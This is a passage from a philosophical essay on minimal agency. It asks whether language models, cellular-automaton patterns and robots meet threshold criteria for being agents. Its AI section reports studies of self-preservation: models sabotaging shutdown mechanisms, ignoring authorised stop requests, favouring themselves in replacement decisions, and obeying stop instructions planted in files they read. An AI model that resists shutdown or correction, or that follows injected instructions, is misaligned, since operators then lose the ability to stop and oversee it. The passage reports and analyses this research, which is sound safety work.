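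Fulda's second objection is that failure is rarely fatal. An animal that misses an insect goes on living. Its existence did not depend on that catch, so such dependence cannot explain why the catch was a goal. Adaptivity partly answers this objection, since conditions can get worse for an animal before they kill it. But missing a single insect may not bring the animal measurably closer to starving.

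Fulda and Denis Walsh have both defended the alternative, an ecological account on which a goal is a state that a system reliably reaches by choosing among its possible responses according to the opportunities and obstacles it meets. It preserves goal-based explanations, but it defines goals, responses and opportunities in terms of one another and does not specify what kind of physical organisation produces them.

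If purpose is only a pattern of causes that maintains a system, then citing the system's goals adds nothing to a causal explanation of its behaviour. Goals can explain behaviour if we take purpose as basic, but then it remains unclear how they fit into the physical world.

Fulda's solution relies on a difference between gold and viscosity. Atomic number determines whether a lump of metal is gold. Honey, water and milk all have viscosity, a resistance to flowing, although their molecules differ greatly. Physicists first identify viscosity by how fluids behave, and then separately explain what the molecules are doing. There is no particular number of molecules at which a collection becomes a viscous fluid.

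Fulda proposes that agency is like viscosity, and that biologists should first identify agents by their flexible pursuit of goals, then use closure of constraints to explain how organisms manage it. Closure would help explain agency but not define it. Identifying agents need not depend on an observer's whim, since we can make a cheetah's prey change course and see whether the cheetah does too.

The proposal deals with the dilemma well, but it has serious drawbacks for a threshold theorist. Fulda accepts that identifying agents by their behaviour leaves borderline cases and no strict dividing line. It may also count some machines as agents. A guided missile that follows a dodging aircraft shows much the same pattern as the cheetah, and Fulda excludes it because its designers supplied the goal. But the pattern of pursuit doesn't show who supplied the goal. To find out, we would have to look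 at the missile's history or its internal organisation, and closure would again determine what counts as an agent.

### Measuring the information that survival depends on

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a measure that could make it easier to assess the claim that survival supplies a standard. They define meaningful information as the information a system needs about its environment to continue existing.

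To find it, they compare two versions of the same situation. In one, the system and its environment develop normally until some chosen time. The other begins with the correlations between them scrambled, so that the system's state reveals nothing about its surroundings, although the system and the environment each have the same range of states as before. The measure is the difference in viability, V, at the end:

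ΔV = V(normal) − V(scrambled)

If we swapped rocks between fields, about as many would be intact a year later, so ΔV is close to zero. ΔV is also low for a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean and checked after an hour. But birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die if we put them in a strange forest. The hurricane's low ΔV gives threshold theorists another reason not to count hurricanes as agents, since they need a supply of energy to persist but hardly need information about where they are.

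Consider a bird whose only food is in one of two trees, each equally likely. The bird remembers which tree it is and has time to visit only one before it starves. With its memory intact, it always survives. With its memory scrambled, it chooses the right tree half the time. If V is the probability of survival, then

ΔV = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Kolchinsky and Wolpert generally prefer a different V, the negative of the system's entropy, which measures how widely its possible states are spread. Suppose that a surviving bird always ends up in the same state, while a starved one decays into any of eight equally likely states. Without scrambling, the entropy is zero. With scrambling, one state has a probability of 1/2 and eight have a probability of 1/16 each, so

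entropy = ½ × log₂ 2 + 8 × 1/16 × log₂ 16 = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 bits

and ΔV is 2.5 bits. The bird has the same memory in both calculations, but the answers are in different units and need not rank two animals in the same order.

Most of a system's information may be irrelevant to its survival. If the bird also had 1,000 bits of information that made no difference to its survival, we could scramble them all without lowering V, so only one bit in 1,001 would be meaningful. Information can also be harmful. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would have a negative ΔV, which is about as close as a measurement comes to showing that something is acting wrongly by its own standard.

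The result depends on the observer's choices, however, even if V always means the probability of survival:

| Choice | Normal survival | Scrambled survival | ΔV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, with the food equally likely to be in either tree | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One hour, too short for any bird to starve | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One year, with the food in the left-hand tree 99% of the time | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
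| One year, with the trees counted as part of the system | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, a scrambled memory still usually points to the left-hand tree, because most memories do. In the last row, the link between the memory and the food is inside the system, so scrambling the system's link to the outside world doesn't change that internal link.

The choice of the viability function, V, matters most. A system can have low entropy without being alive. If all starved birds decayed into the same state, a population that had completely starved would have the same entropy as one that had completely survived. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist sets the viability function from outside, but they argue that it is still less arbitrary than an ordinary goal, because it applies to any physical system and because almost any other goal requires the system to exist. They also hope that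 researchers will one day be able to derive it from how the system and its environment behave together.

For the other choices, they suggest searching for the boundary, time scale and starting conditions that give the most meaningful information, which they think might identify agents automatically. Abel and colleagues treat the choice of a rule for selecting frames as an open question, and someone would still have to choose this rule. But applying the same rule to rocks, hurricanes and birds would leave an observer much less freedom than drawing each boundary by hand, and the results could include agents the observer hadn't expected.

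## Whether current AI systems meet the criteria

It is roughly clear what the candidate agent is when the question is about a bacterium, but hard to say when it is about a chatbot. A large language model is a program that takes a text and calculates which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The company that owns the weights runs copies of them on many machines, and other software adds instructions, stores notes and connects the model to tools, although the user sees a single partner in conversation.

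### What the candidate agent is

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which part of this arrangement could be a mind, and their list of candidates applies equally to agency. One candidate is the model, meaning its architecture and weights. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects it because a model is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. Another candidate is the hardware, but a server in New York may process one message and a server in Texas the next, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once.

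Many philosophers prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs through one conversation, regardless of the hardware. Chalmers prefers the thread, a conversation that can pass from one model to another when a service switches between them. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread, and they also take seriously the persona, the character a model maintains, such as a helpful assistant.

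Software that works on tasks has more parts. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system for improving such software, divides it into the weights, fixed instructions called the system prompt, code that passes the model's requests to tools, and code that extracts an answer. Engineers call everything except the weights the scaffold. The scaffold typically runs the model in a loop and feeds the result of each step back to the model as text. The widest candidate is the whole service, together with the company that trains the model, pays for its electricity and sells access to it.

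*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and describes how quickly this becomes difficult. An agent may receive new weights, a changed prompt and new conversations. Someone may also copy it, making it unclear which copy is the original. A dividing bacterium raises the same puzzle, but nobody doubts that there are two bacteria afterwards, because each maintains itself. Autonomy theorists would look for self-maintenance in software too. Having coherent beliefs and persisting through a conversation are different requirements, so the best candidate for a mind may not be the best candidate for a self-maintaining individual.

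### The case against language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions of the 2009 definition to language models. They find that the models lack individuality and normativity but partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry.

They argue that a language model lacks individuality because people and machines outside it produce and sustain it, rather than the model doing so itself. They also find it hard to say what the system would be. The input is an array of numbers, and the network is a set of operations that transform it. The hardware works the same way whatever it is processing, even when it is processing nothing.

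On normativity, they point out that a living system degrades unless it acts, whereas a language model does not. The model's standard of correctness comes from a loss function, a formula engineers choose to measure how far its predictions are from the training text. They add that a model can often find errors in its earlier output when asked, but does not notice them otherwise. They call its output "purpose-structured" because the model learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, but they deny that the model has any purposes itself.

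Their finding on asymmetry is mixed. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives. It then has no internal state, they say, so its calculation follows a fixed course to the next token. However, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and with added memory, planning and tools, a model can partly change that course.

The finding on individuality should be enough for a negative verdict, since the other two conditions presuppose an individual. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, again conclude that models do not meet the criteria, while acknowledging that models now come with memory and tools. What models can do has changed quickly, but how they exist has not, and the conclusion rests on premises about both.

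### Memory, planning and error correction

As a language model processes each token, it stores vectors that index and hold information, and it uses them to process later tokens, so the claim that it has no internal state was always too strong. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, from 8 sets of stored vectors in each of 80 layers at each of 100 earlier positions. The model therefore carries forward much more than the words of the conversation. But the vectors are not a separate memory, because the transcript and the weights together determine all of them, and a server that deleted them could recalculate them.

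Many systems now have a separate memory as well. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examines a social network whose members are all AI agents. Files describing an agent's personality sit near the start of every text its model processes, and the agents kept distinct voices and preferred topics across sessions. The agents also write to one another without a person typing each prompt, although people set them up.

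The premise about planning has aged worst. Barandiaran and Almendros cited studies in which language models handled complex plans badly, and warned that mistakes accumulate when nobody is watching. A baker with 98% accuracy, they wrote, could still end up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step succeeds with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, and nothing puts mistakes right, the chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is

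0.98ⁿ

The baker's chance of getting through every step is 82% for 10 steps, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. Yet models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and such tasks can involve hundreds of steps. Models must therefore make far fewer mistakes than the baker, or correct many of them as they work. If the baker caught nine mistakes out of ten, the chance of getting through 100 steps would rise from 13% to 82%.

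A coding agent does correct mistakes in this way. It runs a test, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty function without input from the user. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the error message is itself a prompt. But a bacterium also needs a chemical signal before it changes course, so this reply would remove the contrast they want to draw.

There is also evidence of planning and of something like monitoring inside the models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared a language model's moves across a grid with the best possible ones. It also reconstructed a rough map, including the goal, from the model's internal activity, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. The Brief (2026) summarises an experiment in which Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov trained models in a maze with rewards and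 punishments, then extracted patterns of activity that represented success and failure. Adding the failure pattern led to negative emotional language and refusals in tasks unrelated to mazes. The patterns existed before the maze training, so the models had probably learned them from text. A model can therefore represent that things are going badly, but this does not show whose standard it is applying.

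Giving a model tools removes most of the reason for denying that it meets the asymmetry criterion. A coding agent that chooses which file to open and which notes to keep changes the conditions of its later interactions. How much of this asymmetry belongs to the model depends on where the agent's boundary is. If the scaffold's loop is outside the agent, something else restarts the model after every step, but if the loop is inside, the whole system keeps itself active until the task is complete. Abel and colleagues' point about the observer's choice of boundary is much stronger here than for a cell, which maintains its own boundary.

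### Self-production and the source of the standard

Greater ability does not affect the other premises. A file of weights, like a rock, does not have to do anything to persist, and it can sit on a disk for a year and work exactly as before. A running conversation needs constant power, but it normally does nothing to secure it, and pausing the conversation does not make its stored vectors decay.

Language models also do badly on the version of the threshold that replaces metabolism with habits. Their fixed weights don't strengthen with use or weaken without it. Within one conversation, a tone the model adopts early makes similar text more likely later, which faintly resembles a self-sustaining habit. The more lasting traits usually come from designers, and Jonas would have called an identity of this kind loaned. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) locates an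 agent's identity in the scaffold because a designer can enforce it there. For example, an assistant "focused on privacy" needs text about privacy in its context.

A system that alters itself does not necessarily come closer to meeting the criteria. *SIA* describes a system that updates both the weights and the scaffold of an agent, but the old weights would have lasted without the update. A separate program, the grader, calculates the reward, so the standard of improvement does not come from the agent's need to maintain itself.

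The service and the company together form a loop, since the model's answers bring in the money that keeps it running. But the loop belongs to the company, which some threshold accounts may count as an agent. Each model is a replaceable part, because the company can withdraw it, sell access to its successor and carry on. Sales of a best-selling drug also fund its manufacture, but people don't conclude from this that the drug is an agent.

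The fact that engineers chose the loss function matters less than Barandiaran and Almendros suggest, since no animal chose the pressures under which its ancestors evolved. Their better argument is that nothing in a model's present organisation depends on meeting the standard set by the loss function. Once training ends, a model can predict badly without any of its own processes breaking down, although its owner may decide to replace it.

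### Whether resisting shutdown would show a norm

Behaviour that favours a model's continuation might seem to fill this gap, since it looks as if the model has a stake in something. Theorists of AI risk have long predicted such behaviour from capable systems. They argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot reach the goal once switched off, an argument known as instrumental convergence.

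Several groups have tested language models for self-preservation. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models in 2025. Several models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task, at rates of up to 97% when explicitly instructed not to. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) notes a criticism of this work by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who think the models may have been responding to conflicting instructions rather than pursuing survival.

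A later evaluation, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), reduced this ambiguity. It inserted a request to stop into recorded work sessions and gave each model a way to check that the request came from the authorised operator. It tested seven recent models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each session, for 63,000 tests in all. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on a set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any collection, 11.7%, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. On the command-line tasks with no way to check the request, Qwen failed to stop in 47.5% of tests and Fable 5 in 23.0%.

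The reasons models gave were mostly about work or authority. In the developers' sessions, 26% of the responses that failed to comply put the task first, and 21% called the request suspicious. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not establish what caused the behaviour. But the results fit the stated reasons. In all three collections, models stopped most often when told that the task had been cancelled. A model that wanted to go on existing would have as much reason to continue after a cancellation as after any other request. An agent that hurries to complete its task also brings its own run to an end.

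Migliarini and colleagues looked for self-preservation in a model's judgements. They asked each model to decide whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly higher. In one version, the prompt told the model that it was the system in use, and in the other that it was the proposed replacement. The scores were the same in both. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model favoured itself both times:

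(scenarios where it keeps the old system when it is the old one and installs the new system when it is the new one) / (all scenarios)

A consistent judge would score close to zero, but 13 of the 23 models scored above 40% across 1,000 scenarios. Scores ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that did not reason before answering. Reasoning first generally lowered the score, and for one small Qwen model it fell from 85.6% to 41.6%. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model lowered the bias, and describing it as a competitor raised it.

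These results are worrying for anyone who wants impartial advice from a model, but they are weak evidence that the model has a norm of its own. The weights were the same in both roles, and the model defended whichever system the prompt identified it as. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) also suggests that what a model defends depends on what it has learned to treat as itself. When researchers gave five models a conception of themselves as an agent with several components, the models rejected deletion of their parameters in 19% to 70% of responses. Four of the five rejected it more often when they conceived of themselves as their weights.

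*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) rightly concludes from its own test that a choice to keep running does not demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. Even a proven motive might not be enough for autonomy theorists, because they care whether the goal or the need to go on existing comes first. A bacterium has goals because it must act to go on existing, whereas in the argument from instrumental convergence, the system needs to go on existing because it has a goal, which someone else may have supplied. A homing torpedo that dodged defensive fire would be protecting itself in this second way. Self-continuation would support normativity if it kept up processes that make up the system and would otherwise run down, but none of these evaluations tested for that.

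### Accounts that admit language models

Other theorists think that a goal can come from a history of learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets the 2009 definition aside as too specifically biological. He proposes that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs for the sake of their later effects. On this account, AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, is not an agent, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN, which learned to play Atari games, is an agent because it learned by reinforcement and could learn to make moves that score nothing immediately but lead to high scores later.

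DQN does this by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose that a move earns nothing, so R = 0, but leads to a state worth 10. If γ = 0.9 and the current estimate is 2, the result is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate rises. Credit for the later reward passes back to the move that made it possible.

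A language model that has only learned to predict the next word fails Butlin's test, because nothing it produced in training affected what it saw next. A model trained by reinforcement learning on conversations or longer tasks can pass. Lecture slides from Sorbonne Université report that Butlin now counts chatbots tuned with human feedback as agents, with the reservation that their training covers single prompts and not whole conversations. They also report that he has no reservations about counting language agents that evaluate their own work. Butlin writes in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that reinforcement learners which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. A coding agent that has learned over long tasks would very probably qualify as a minimal agent.

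Butlin's account has an advantage over self-maintenance accounts because it gives a chess move a standard of success unrelated to survival. It also implies that a model remains an agent after its weights are frozen, since its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. A drawback, which Butlin accepts, is that a perfect copy of a living person, assembled by chance, would not be an agent at first. An autonomy theorist would say that the copy is an agent and the frozen model is not. It is hard to believe that the copy could not act when she reached for a glass of water, so a history of learning is probably not necessary for agency, though it might still be sufficient.

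*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines an agent by its present ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways, and explicitly allows for artificial agents. The rough map in the grid experiment is a step towards this ability.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also propose a threshold that does not require life. What an agent does must always depend on its environment, its repertoire of possible responses, and a history of what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and its actions must change these in turn. They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but that a design with memory and tools might become one. Present systems are closer to that design, so the same threshold might now give a different answer. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms have this kind of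 independence, because a cell's reaction to light seems to depend on what kind of cell it is and not on what it has learned. They might therefore admit a coding agent and exclude a bacterium, which is the reverse of Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses a less demanding notion of agency and describes language models as having agency without intelligence. As Barandiaran and Almendros summarise his view, an agent must be able to perform actions and be independent enough to do so without outside direction. They object that on this view every output counts as an action. The objection is fair against a theory of what really acts, but Floridi's notion still describes what changes when people hand a task over to software.

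Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes much further in the other direction than Barandiaran and Almendros. He argues that people supply all the norms in a conversation with a language model, because only they hold one another to account for what they say. In his view, nothing the model does could prove otherwise, since making a commitment means having a position in a social practice, and greater ability does not confer one. He leaves open whether future institutions could give models such a position. His argument is better suited to responsibility than to minimal agency, because accounts of minimal agency often include bacteria, which nobody holds to account.

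### Social roles and persuadability

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, think that asking whether chatbots pass a threshold gets in the way of more useful questions. One of their cases is CarynAI, a chatbot marketed by an influencer as a "virtual girlfriend", which had around 1,000 customers paying a dollar a minute in May 2023. Another is a crash in a car on autopilot. Investigators dividing the blame have to separate the car's decisions from the driver's, and the car may be very capable on a motorway but much less so in a crowded city. Symons and Abumusab therefore prefer to distinguish kinds and degrees of agency.

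The thresholds they criticise require consciousness, beliefs or intentions. The 2009 definition requires none of these, but it also excludes chatbots, so the objection still applies. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil answer that the category affects how people treat a thing, because we trust agents but only rely on machines, and we need safeguards when we are only relying on something. Both sides can keep most of their position, since investigators can find out which component failed to brake without first deciding whether the car is an agent, and a company can harm lonely customers with a chatbot that is not an agent.

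Levin thinks it is too early to say where any given AI belongs on his continuum, but his test suggests a rough position. All the methods he describes work on a language model. Engineers can alter its weights directly, rewrite its system prompt as if it were a setpoint, or reward some of its outputs. A user can also give it a reason in words, which takes the least effort and knowledge. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models divide money in simple games. Most favoured equal shares, but the researchers could reliably shift them towards larger payoffs by reframing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. On this evidence, a language model belongs near the human end of the continuum.

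That position needs some qualification, because a change made in conversation usually disappears with the conversation unless the system saves it. A system can also be easy to steer without being responsive to reasons, and Levin's ratio of control to effort does not distinguish the two. Biyani and colleagues placed unauthorised requests to stop inside files and query results that models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Fable 5 in one. A person who obeyed any instruction she read would be easy to control, but we would not think her especially open to argument.

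### The candidates compared

The table applies the three conditions of the 2009 definition to each candidate. When a candidate fails the individuality condition, the entries for asymmetry and normativity show how it would do on those conditions if it were an individual.

| Candidate | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | No, the file lasts without any activity | No, it does nothing until someone runs it | No | No |
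| One running conversation | No, although each step draws on earlier ones | Partly, since its output becomes its input | No, it does not depend on meeting any standard | No |
| A model with memory and tools | No, its parts do not maintain one another | Largely, if the scaffold counts as part of it | Not shown, though it can detect and correct failures | No |
| The service and its company | Possibly, through activities that sustain one another | Yes, it changes how it deals with customers and suppliers | Possibly, since it can become insolvent | Possibly, but the agent is the company |

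A model that fails every condition in the 2009 definition can still finish a day's programming, and the definition can't be used to predict the limits of its abilities. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves criticise dismissive descriptions of language models for ignoring both the models' real capacities and the risks that come with them.

A system that doesn't qualify as an agent can still be dangerous, just as viruses cause epidemics even though most threshold accounts exclude them. In the developers' sessions that Biyani and colleagues used, 61% of the noncompliant responses came after the model had checked the request and received confirmation that it was genuine. An operator who needs the model to stop faces the same problem whether or not the model had a norm of its own.

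## Whether an artificial system could meet the criteria without being alive

Language models fail the 2009 definition mainly on individuality, because their parts do not keep one another going. Threshold theorists disagree about whether engineers could build a machine without this defect. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the organisation that agency requires as "not restricted to living organisms", so it could arise in any medium that lets processes sustain one another. Others think that only living things can have it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) traces the split to how enactivists understand autonomy. Strict enactivists tie it to metabolism, whereas more permissive ones accept synthetic self-maintenance.

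Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, objects to enactivists who equate cognition with life, partly on the grounds that a theory of cognition should leave room for artificial intelligence. This is a reason not to rule out non-living agents by definition, but it doesn't show that they are possible. Modellers have tried to show that they are by building one.

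### Patterns that rebuild themselves

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, started from a simulated world with no bodies, sensors or motors. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares, each holding a value that changes by a rule that looks only at nearby squares. In the version they used, called Lenia, the values vary continuously between 0 and 1. In outline,

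new value = old value + growth(weighted sum of nearby values)

Under most rules, any pattern either spreads across the grid or vanishes. Hamon and colleagues wanted rules under which a pattern would hold together, move, and survive collisions. Each rule consisted of ten growth terms, with 132 adjustable parameters in total, so the researchers automated the search.

Each run of the search began with 40 random settings of the rule and the starting pattern, and recorded where each pattern ended up. In each of the next 120 rounds, the program chose a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern had reached, and took the stored setting whose pattern had come closest. It often made random changes to that setting, then adjusted it by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in whichever direction reduces the error. Half of the grid contained randomly placed obstacles that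 destroyed any part of a pattern that entered them, so a pattern had to recover from damage to get further.

Hamon and colleagues counted a pattern as an agent if it stayed in one piece for longer than the training period, moved a minimum distance, and survived at least 95% of the obstacle tests. They ran the search ten times and gave a random search the same number of simulations.

| | Guided search | Random search |
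|---|---|---|
| Simulations | About 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Patterns that also passed the obstacle test | 261 | 20 |

The guided search found 13 times as many agents as the random search because it found many more moving patterns. A smaller share of its moving patterns passed the obstacle test (54%, against 67% for the random search), but its best patterns were faster and more robust.

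The ten best patterns almost always survived grids with up to 48 obstacles, and coped with walls and dead ends that the search had never included. They survived when the squares updated at irregular times, and most survived being rescaled. Fast-moving obstacles and heavy noise often destroyed them. When the researchers erased part of a pattern, it regrew and changed direction. The patterns avoided obstacles in the same way, because they had no sensors and obstacles affected them only by deforming them. Some patterns stayed separate when they met, though they were made of identical squares, and some collisions produced a third pattern.

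These patterns have a fair claim to individuality, because they move by growing at the front and dissolving at the back, and so persist only by constantly rebuilding themselves. They also have some claim to asymmetry, because the way a damaged pattern reorganises changes its direction and so affects what it runs into next. If the turn helps the pattern survive, the pattern has at least a candidate for a norm.

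The weakest point is that Lenia's patterns consume nothing. Lenia does not conserve matter, so a pattern can grow without taking material from anywhere. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding a need for food or energy, and a later version, Flow Lenia, conserves mass and makes patterns compete for it. If a pattern doesn't need to obtain anything, the only threat to it is damage, and Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno would exclude it because it has no energy to manage.

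### Habits in a simulated robot

Lenia patterns maintain a body of sorts. Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applied the 2009 definition to the other candidate for self-maintenance, a habit. He simulated a simple robot whose sensors and motors are connected to a medium that stores the combinations of sensor and motor states the robot has passed through. When the robot returns to a similar combination, the medium pushes its motors to do what they did before. Stored combinations strengthen when the robot revisits them and fade when it does not, so a pattern of behaviour can persist by making the robot repeat it.

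A simplified equation shows how this gives a habit something like a viability limit. Let w be the strength of the habit and f the fraction of time the robot spends on it. If the habit gains strength at a rate g while the robot performs it and loses strength at a constant rate d, then

dw/dt = g·f − d

With g = 10 and d = 1, the habit lasts only if it takes up at least a tenth of the robot's time. The programmer chose both rates but did not give the habit the goal of staying above that minimum.

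Egbert considers the individuality condition met. He argues that specific structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that benefit their own viability. Asymmetry and normativity are more doubtful, and he notes that they interact. A habit might change the robot's behaviour in a way that happens to preserve the habit, much as a cell may happen to benefit from a leak. The change counts as regulation only if it depends on the habit's viability. Egbert therefore compares the adaptation with two kinds of bacterial chemotaxis, one that depends on the state of the metabolism and one that does not.

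Habits may not resemble the first kind. A hungry cell can search harder for food, but a fading habit has less influence on the motors, and so less power to make the robot return to it. Unless something else in the medium compensates, the habit keeps weakening. So a habit can be precarious and still lack Di Paolo's adaptivity, which requires a system to correct its own decline.

### The argument that agency is not computational

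Both models are computer programs, and Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, deny that a program could be an agent, however lifelike its behaviour. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism lives in a "large world", where indefinitely many things might matter and few problems are well defined.
2. Before it can follow any rule for solving a problem, it has to pick out what is relevant.
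3. What is relevant to it depends on its goals, and it has goals of its own because it must keep producing itself or die.
4. An algorithm exists in a "small world", a fixed set of symbols and operations in which every problem is already defined, and its purposes come from outside.
5. So an algorithm never faces the problem of relevance, and neither it nor a machine that runs it is an agent.

They add that an organism's goals, possible actions and the opportunities around it continually shape one another, and conclude that no algorithm can completely capture this process.

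Barandiaran and colleagues could accept most of the third step, since they too derive norms from precariousness. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, especially its premise that fixing a program's basic operations also fixes what can matter to anything the program gives rise to. The best reply is that this does not follow. Lenia's rule for a growing pattern refers only to numbers and nearby squares. A collision can be harmless or fatal depending on the pattern's structure, and Hamon's group had to run tests to find out which. A cell's chemistry also follows fixed laws, yet sugar matters to some cells and not to others.

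Jaeger and colleagues could answer that physical processes, unlike algorithms, do not obviously consist of discrete steps, and that the states a Lenia grid can reach are all fixed in advance. But it is unclear why a fixed set of possible states would rule out something that needs some of them and not others. Their argument is more convincing about the programs people actually write, most of which get both their problems and their measure of success from outside.

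Even if the argument succeeds, it does not exclude every artificial system. Jaeger and colleagues use "machines" to mean physical implementations of algorithms. A protocell that chemists assembled from scratch would be artificial but would not run a program.

### Materials, history and hardware

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, would probably exclude the assembled protocell too. They think only cells can express minimal agency and give three reasons why machines are unlikely to have any.

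Their first premise is that what an organism does is inseparable from the DNA, proteins and membranes it is made of, whereas the same software can run on different hardware and a hammer can be wood or steel. This premise is too strong as it stands. They mention ice fish, whose blood carries oxygen without red blood cells, so one function can survive at least some changes of material. That does not show that silicon would work, but the premise needs more support than the fact that all known agents are made of similar materials.

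Soto and Sonnenschein's second reason is historical, since an organism comes from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can start spontaneously. But the first cells cannot have come from earlier cells, so if agency required a parent organism, it could never have begun. Soto and Sonnenschein could reply that a lineage becomes historical gradually, but then an artificial lineage presumably could too.

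The third and strongest reason is that an AI system cannot produce or repair the hardware it runs on, whereas a cell makes its own components. The best reply is that the 2009 definition does not require a system to manufacture its parts, and that self-repair is an engineering problem anyway. The definition of closure of constraints does not rule out a colony of robots that mined its own metals and built its own replacements.

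*A Matter of Time* suggests a more precise way to describe what such a colony would need. It uses a model by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr that distinguishes fabrication, the making of parts, from assembly. Removing relations from the full model yields a partial ordering of simpler systems, with elementary reaction networks at the bottom. An engineer might use such an ordering to identify which relations a machine lacks.

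If the colony succeeded, some threshold theorists would say it was alive. Moreno and Mossio count any closed system as living if it can modify how it interacts with its surroundings. Their stricter threshold excludes non-living agents by definition, but not artificial ones.

### Simulating self-maintenance

Jaeger and colleagues also distinguish simulating a process from carrying it out, and think that people who confuse the two mistake the map for the territory. In a computer model of a bacterium, for example, some of the numbers represent sugar, but there is no sugar to eat, and no membrane breaks if the model cell bursts.

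The objection that simulating a process is not the same as carrying it out is harder to apply to a Lenia pattern, which is not a model of any particular organism. Some activities can also be carried out entirely in software. Two programs that play chess against each other play a real game, because a game requires only legal moves, whereas a simulated stomach digests nothing. We therefore have to ask whether software can actually maintain itself, as it can play chess, or can only simulate self-maintenance, as it does digestion.

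If self-maintenance requires only mutual dependence, a pattern in Lenia maintains itself and does not merely represent something that does. The values in a Lenia grid are physical states of a computer's memory, and later values depend on earlier ones. If someone erases enough of a pattern, the rest disappears for good. If self-maintenance instead means channelling matter and energy, as it does for Moreno and Mossio, the pattern only simulates it.

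A processor performs the same update on every square of a grid, whether the grid contains a flourishing pattern or nothing. This does not settle whether the pattern can be an agent, because a carbon atom also obeys the same laws in a live bacterium as in a dead one. If such uniformity at the lower level ruled out agency, bacteria could not be agents either.

A better objection is that a Lenia pattern depends on the update rule, the memory and the power supply but maintains none of them. A bacterium also depends on things it does not maintain, such as the pond bed, but it makes many of the structures that channel its own activity, whereas the pattern makes none, except perhaps its own shape. This is a good reason to deny that the pattern has closure of constraints. It does not affect whether the pattern meets the 2009 definition, because that definition allows the medium to count as part of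 the environment.

### Robots with needs

A physical robot at least deals in real energy. Some engineers give robots internal variables to regulate, in imitation of body temperature or blood sugar. Suppose that a learning robot stores a number E, which its designer calls "energy", and receives a penalty of

(E − E*)²

where E* is the designer's target. If E = 60 and E* = 100, the penalty is 1,600. The robot may learn to do whatever raises E, and an observer may say that it is hungry. But if the designer changes E* to 60, the penalty falls to zero although nothing has happened to the robot's body. The standard belongs to the formula.

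*Interoceptive machine framework* argues that regulating internal variables can make machines more robust and adaptive, whether or not it gives them autonomy. That is a sensible reason to build such machines, and it doesn't depend on calling the penalty a need.

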